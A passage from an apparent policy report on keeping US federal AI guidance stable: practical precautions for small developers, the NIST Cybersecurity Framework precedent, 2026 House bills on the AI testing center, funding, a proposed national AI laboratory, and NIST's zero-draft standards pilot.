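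For each procedure, a smaller developer should record the title, number and date of the guidance document it used, and whether it was a draft. This might take two hours to set up and a few minutes per document after that. The record lets the company see which procedures a new edition affects, even if NIST renumbers the document or changes "AI" to "SI" in the title. It doesn't help if a contract requires the latest version.

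A smaller developer can keep copies of the federal guidance it uses. Four hours a year is probably enough to save the documents, the published test results and the exact version of any software. The company has to do this before the guidance is withdrawn, because the EEOC removed its documents within a week of the revocation, and its remaining AI page had broken links in 2026. The company should also keep its own test records, which may be its best evidence if somebody sues. But saved guidance can go out of date, and old software can stop working or develop security holes.

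The company could keep its testing method separate from the policy language by writing its own instruction: "Compare selection rates between groups every month, and investigate any ratio below 80% that is unlikely to be chance." It would list the federal sources and the reasons for the test elsewhere. If an agency then renamed or dropped a source, the instruction could stay the same.

This separation might take 20 hours. Rewriting the four documents in the table would take 82 hours, so the separation would save 41 if it halved that. The company would still have to make and defend some judgment calls itself, because choosing 80% as the threshold and deciding which groups to compare are partly policy decisions.

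A smaller developer can keep a second source for anything that needs upkeep. Hugging Face points to open testing software from the UK AI Security Institute and Singapore's Digital Trust Center. If NIST drops an item from the AI RMF, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* can help the developer find similar material in ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU's AI Act. I'd allow 40 hours a year for learning a second tool and checking for new attacks and test results.

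Running an open model also helps, because the company can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. The center's findings about GLM-5.2 then stay relevant longer than findings about a model that its developer keeps changing. But they don't fully cover the company's product, because adapting a model can weaken its safeguards and attackers will keep developing new attacks.

A second source may also be less independent than it looks. Hugging Face built its tools partly around the AI RMF's questions, so they could miss the same risks the framework misses. And if two sources lead to different conclusions about whether a model is safe enough to read résumés, the engineer and the product manager still have to decide which to trust.

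Together, these precautions would take about 66 hours in the first year, or roughly an eighth of the time the company has for safety work. I'd start with the records and the copies, which take only six of those hours.

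## Would a statute, more money or outside standards bodies make the guidance steadier?

A statute would probably keep the testing center open and stop presidents from renaming it. But none of the main bills that Congress considered in 2026 would protect what the center publishes. More money would help keep the guidance up to date. Outside standards bodies could put some of it outside a president's control, but their standards take longer to produce and usually aren't free. NIST has already produced one voluntary framework that lasted, and the law behind it doesn't seem to be the main reason it did.

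### The framework that lasted

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide to protecting computer systems. President Obama called for it in Executive Order 13636 in February 2013, and NIST released version 1.0 a year later. In December 2014, Congress gave the work a basis in law by passing the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act and directing NIST to keep supporting voluntary, industry-led standards for reducing cyber risks.

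President Trump could have revoked Obama's order in 2017, but he left it in place and that May signed Executive Order 13800, which required federal agencies to use the framework. NIST was already revising the framework. It published a draft of version 1.1 ten days before Trump took office, a second draft in December 2017 and the final version in April 2018. Version 2.0 followed in February 2024, under President Biden.

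The 2014 law can't fully explain this, because the AI RMF has a similar basis in the 2020 Act and the White House still ordered a rewrite. At least three other conditions probably helped:

- Presidents of both parties wanted fewer break-ins, and nothing in the framework looked like a position in a dispute about society. The AI RMF covers fairness and bias, as Congress required.
- Federal agencies had to use the framework from 2017, so a sudden change would have disrupted the government's own work. No president appears to have given agencies an equivalent order about the AI RMF.
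- The framework refers readers to detailed standards published elsewhere, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. NIST can leave its own text alone while other bodies update the details. AI testing is younger and has fewer settled standards to refer to.

Political agreement was probably the most important of these causes, though it's hard to separate them with only one case. Trump would hardly have told agencies to use a document he considered partisan. If that's right, NIST's advice on securing AI systems should outlast its advice on bias, whatever Congress does.

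The Cybersecurity Framework's stability also had a drawback, since nearly six years passed between versions 1.1 and 2.0. That gap may be tolerable for a list of things a secure organization should do, but six-year-old advice on testing AI agents would be close to useless.

### What the bills would put into law

The center has a weaker legal footing than either framework. Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop, so a commerce secretary could probably close it without congressional approval.

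Three proposals would change this. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wrote the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which covers only the center. Its committee version is the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (House Science Committee, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

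| | American Leadership in AI Act | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Testing and research that the center "may" do | Security tests, voluntary testing agreements, help with standards | 27 duties, including licensing private auditors |
| Funding authorized | $10 million, for 2027 only | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
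| Director | NIST's director or a designee | Chosen by Commerce | Chosen by Commerce |
| Must publish its tests of models? | No | No, the director decides | No, only summaries of audit findings |
| Expires after | 6 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status in early December 2026 | Apparently still in committee | Passed committee, apparently no House vote | Discussion draft, with parts introduced separately |

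Some of the duties would help smaller developers. Under the Great American AI Act, the center would have to develop voluntary guidelines and tools for detecting and labeling AI-made content, a subject that NIST dropped from its consortium's agreement in March 2025. Congress can therefore protect a subject by naming it in a statute. Lieu's bill would write a consortium into law and give it the job of finding gaps in the center's work. Under H.R. 9363, the director would have to seek advice from the private sector, including small businesses, but could decide how much advice was appropriate.

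None of the proposals would make the center independent, because it would stay under the Commerce Department and its director would have no fixed term or protection from being fired. Obernolte's two proposals would also let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This might get technical advice to the president faster, but it would also formalize the closeness that worries critics of the center's informal reporting.

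Lieu's bill has the best safeguard for technical judgment. It would require NIST to apply existing federal rules on scientific integrity to the center, and to let staff, consortium members and the public report violations anonymously. Congress wrote the law behind those rules partly to stop officials from suppressing or distorting government research. A tester whose findings had been weakened could report it, but the bill doesn't guarantee that anyone would publish the original findings.

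### Would these laws have prevented the recent changes?

A statute would have made the center harder to rename. The "super intelligence" order exempts names set by law, so the center would have kept any name Congress gave it. H.R. 9363 would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same acronym, CAISI, as its second name. The bill's table of contents still lists the old title.

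A statute might also have shortened the search for a director, but not by much. H.R. 9363 would give Commerce three months to appoint the first director but set no deadline for replacing one who left.

The reported order to stop publishing test results would have been legal under all three proposals. Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish an evaluation, so an official who wanted the results withheld would only have to persuade or replace the director. Both of Obernolte's proposals also bar the center from releasing information a company has provided without its consent, which could keep even an old result secret if the developer objected.

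The sections on the center wouldn't stop the White House from ordering another rewrite of the AI RMF. Congress could make that harder with a law requiring NIST to take comments on any substantive change, explain each deletion in writing and keep old editions online. The law could also require the center to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days.

Such a law would help with availability and notice. NIST would need more staff time, and urgent advice would need an exemption so that a warning about a new attack didn't have to wait for comments. Developers might resist compulsory summaries, and presidents generally dislike limits on how they direct agencies. The White House could still order a deletion for political reasons and go ahead with it after NIST had collected objections, but a small company would at least know the official reason.

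#### A permanent center that expires

MeriTalk reported that Obernolte wanted to make the center's work on evaluations and standards permanent, but the Great American AI Act would authorize the center for only three years. If Congress passed the act in early 2027, the authorization would end in early 2030, about a year into the next president's term. A president who disliked the center could veto a renewal or not ask for one. Commerce might keep the center going anyway, but it would again lack authorization in statute, as it does now.

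Expiry dates are useful because AI is changing quickly, and a deadline forces Congress to reconsider whether 27 duties written in 2026 still make sense. Lieu's six-year limit is better for a small developer because it would keep the law in force through a whole presidential term after 2028.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest. Obernolte and four other representatives introduced the bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. According to the committee, members added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI that does AI research. The sponsor of an amendment on child safety assessments withdrew it.

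Progress then stopped, and by 17 September none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Three senators, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were reportedly negotiating a separate safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

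Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these proposals in the month after the elections. On 2 December, Arnold and Amdur (2026) were still urging it to act on AI in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters could still attach the center to a larger bill in December, as Congress did with the 2020 Act. Otherwise they will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, although a 29–0 vote suggests they would find support.

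Most of the opposition is to parts of the broader draft other than the center. The Great American AI Act would override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and the draft would require large developers to be audited.

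Obernolte has since moved the audits and transparency rules into their own bill, the FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That should help H.R. 9363 pass, since companies have little reason to fight a bill that gives the center no regulatory power. But a narrow bill is easier for party leaders to put off.

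### What would more money buy?

H.R. 9363 includes $20 million a year for the center, about twice its present budget. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, thought the center might need even more. He backed an increase in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* but didn't want the funding question to hurt the bill's chances later.

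These figures are also only authorizations. Congress must provide the money in a separate spending law each year, and it often provides less than it authorized.

At the $250,000 per specialist assumed earlier, $100 million would pay for 400 people instead of 40, before any spending on computing. But hiring them would be difficult. H.R. 9363 would let Commerce pay special salaries, up to the vice president's, to no more than 15 experts. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove that limit too, but withdrew it.

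More money would mainly help keep guidance up to date, and it should also improve the technical work. The center could test more models and finish more drafts. With $100 million, ten times its current budget, it could afford a program for smaller developers without giving up its work on biological weapons. But money wouldn't fix delays with political causes, such as the hold on updates to the AI RMF Playbook.

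A bigger budget could even make the center more cautious, because it would have more to lose by annoying the people who fund it. The Great American AI Act partly deals with this by letting the center charge fees to auditors and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the ten-person company with the tenant assistant would pay nothing. The director could spend the fees without waiting for Congress.

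The drawback is that the center would depend partly on fees from the companies whose audits it reviews. The draft limits this risk by requiring the center to set fees through public rulemaking and to charge no more than its costs, so a developer couldn't stop paying after a bad result, though it could still lobby for lower fees.

### A laboratory at arm's length

The government could also pay an outside organization to do the testing. Private organizations already run dozens of federally funded research and development centers under long-term agreements with government agencies. Caltech, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

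The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory for the Commerce Department. It would work closely with the center, develop ways to measure AI, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a comparison for the full version, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

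The best argument for the laboratory is that it could make hiring easier. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. A privately run laboratory wouldn't have to follow federal pay rules. It probably couldn't match the companies' salaries, but it could offer researchers more freedom to choose their problems and publish the results. Better hiring would help most with keeping guidance technically grounded and up to date.

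The laboratory would have less political independence than "arm's length" suggests. Commerce would choose the operator, set the goals and ask Congress for the money each year. In a study that the proposal cites, experts thought such laboratories worked best when the sponsor chose the objectives and left the methods to the researchers. But the Energy Department tightened supervision of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints about micromanagement. The contract would also need to include a right to publish, or Commerce could stop the laboratory's reports about as easily as it can stop the center's.

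The proposed mission might also cause problems. Developers might be reluctant to share unreleased models with a laboratory that also advises on whether to restrict their exports. Because the federation presents the laboratory as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, a later president might see it as Trump's project.

The laboratory could also be slow to set up. Recent ones of this kind took about 18 months after the first announcement. If Commerce announced this one in January 2027, it would open around July 2028, four months before the next presidential election. The prototype is probably the better choice because it could start producing results sooner.

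Nobody seems to be campaigning against the laboratory, perhaps because Commerce hasn't tried to create it. The likely objections are cost and duplication. Federal rules require Commerce to show that existing organizations can't meet the need, and a skeptic could reasonably ask why Congress shouldn't give the money to the center instead. The federation answers that the center would still be bound by federal hiring rules, but Congress could loosen those rules for much less than $130 million a year.

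### Giving drafts to standards bodies

NIST is already trying a cheaper approach. In 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts for AI standards that it plans to hand over to outside standards bodies. NIST collects ideas from the public, publishes an outline or draft for comment, and then submits the text to a standards body, whose members can rewrite it freely before voting on it. Early topics include documenting datasets and models, and testing AI systems.

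The White House couldn't edit a finished international standard, just as it can't edit ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose companies following an international testing standard had to compare error rates between groups of users. A president could tell NIST to stop recommending the standard, but the text would stay the same and customers could still cite it in contracts. Standards bodies generally circulate drafts and vote on changes, so this option protects notice and stable wording better than any other here.

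At the start, the administration can still choose the topics, leave out subjects it dislikes or end the pilot. Other members could add the missing subjects later if they persuaded the rest. Companies with a commercial interest in an easy test also sit on these committees, so moving a text out of government doesn't guarantee that technical judgment will decide what it contains.

It also often takes about three years to develop an international standard, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its published standards at least every five years. That pace could suit a template for documenting a dataset, since the basic questions about where data came from don't change much, but it would be far too slow for a list of current attacks on AI agents.

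Access would probably get worse for small companies. NIST's guidance is free, but ISO charges roughly 200 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42001. The tenant company can afford that once, though the cost grows if one standard refers to five others. Helping to write a standard is more expensive because it takes staff time. A two-hour meeting every two weeks for three years adds up to 156 hours, not counting time spent reading drafts. Large developers can assign a specialist to this work, so the finished standards may suit their products better.

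The zero drafts don't seem to face organized opposition, but small companies and consumer groups have long made this complaint about standards bodies in general. Lieu's bill would help a little with a pilot program to support standards meetings in the United States, which would save American companies some travel. NIST could help more by keeping its drafts free online after it hands them over. The tenant company could then use the draft right away and pay for the final standard only if a customer asked for it.
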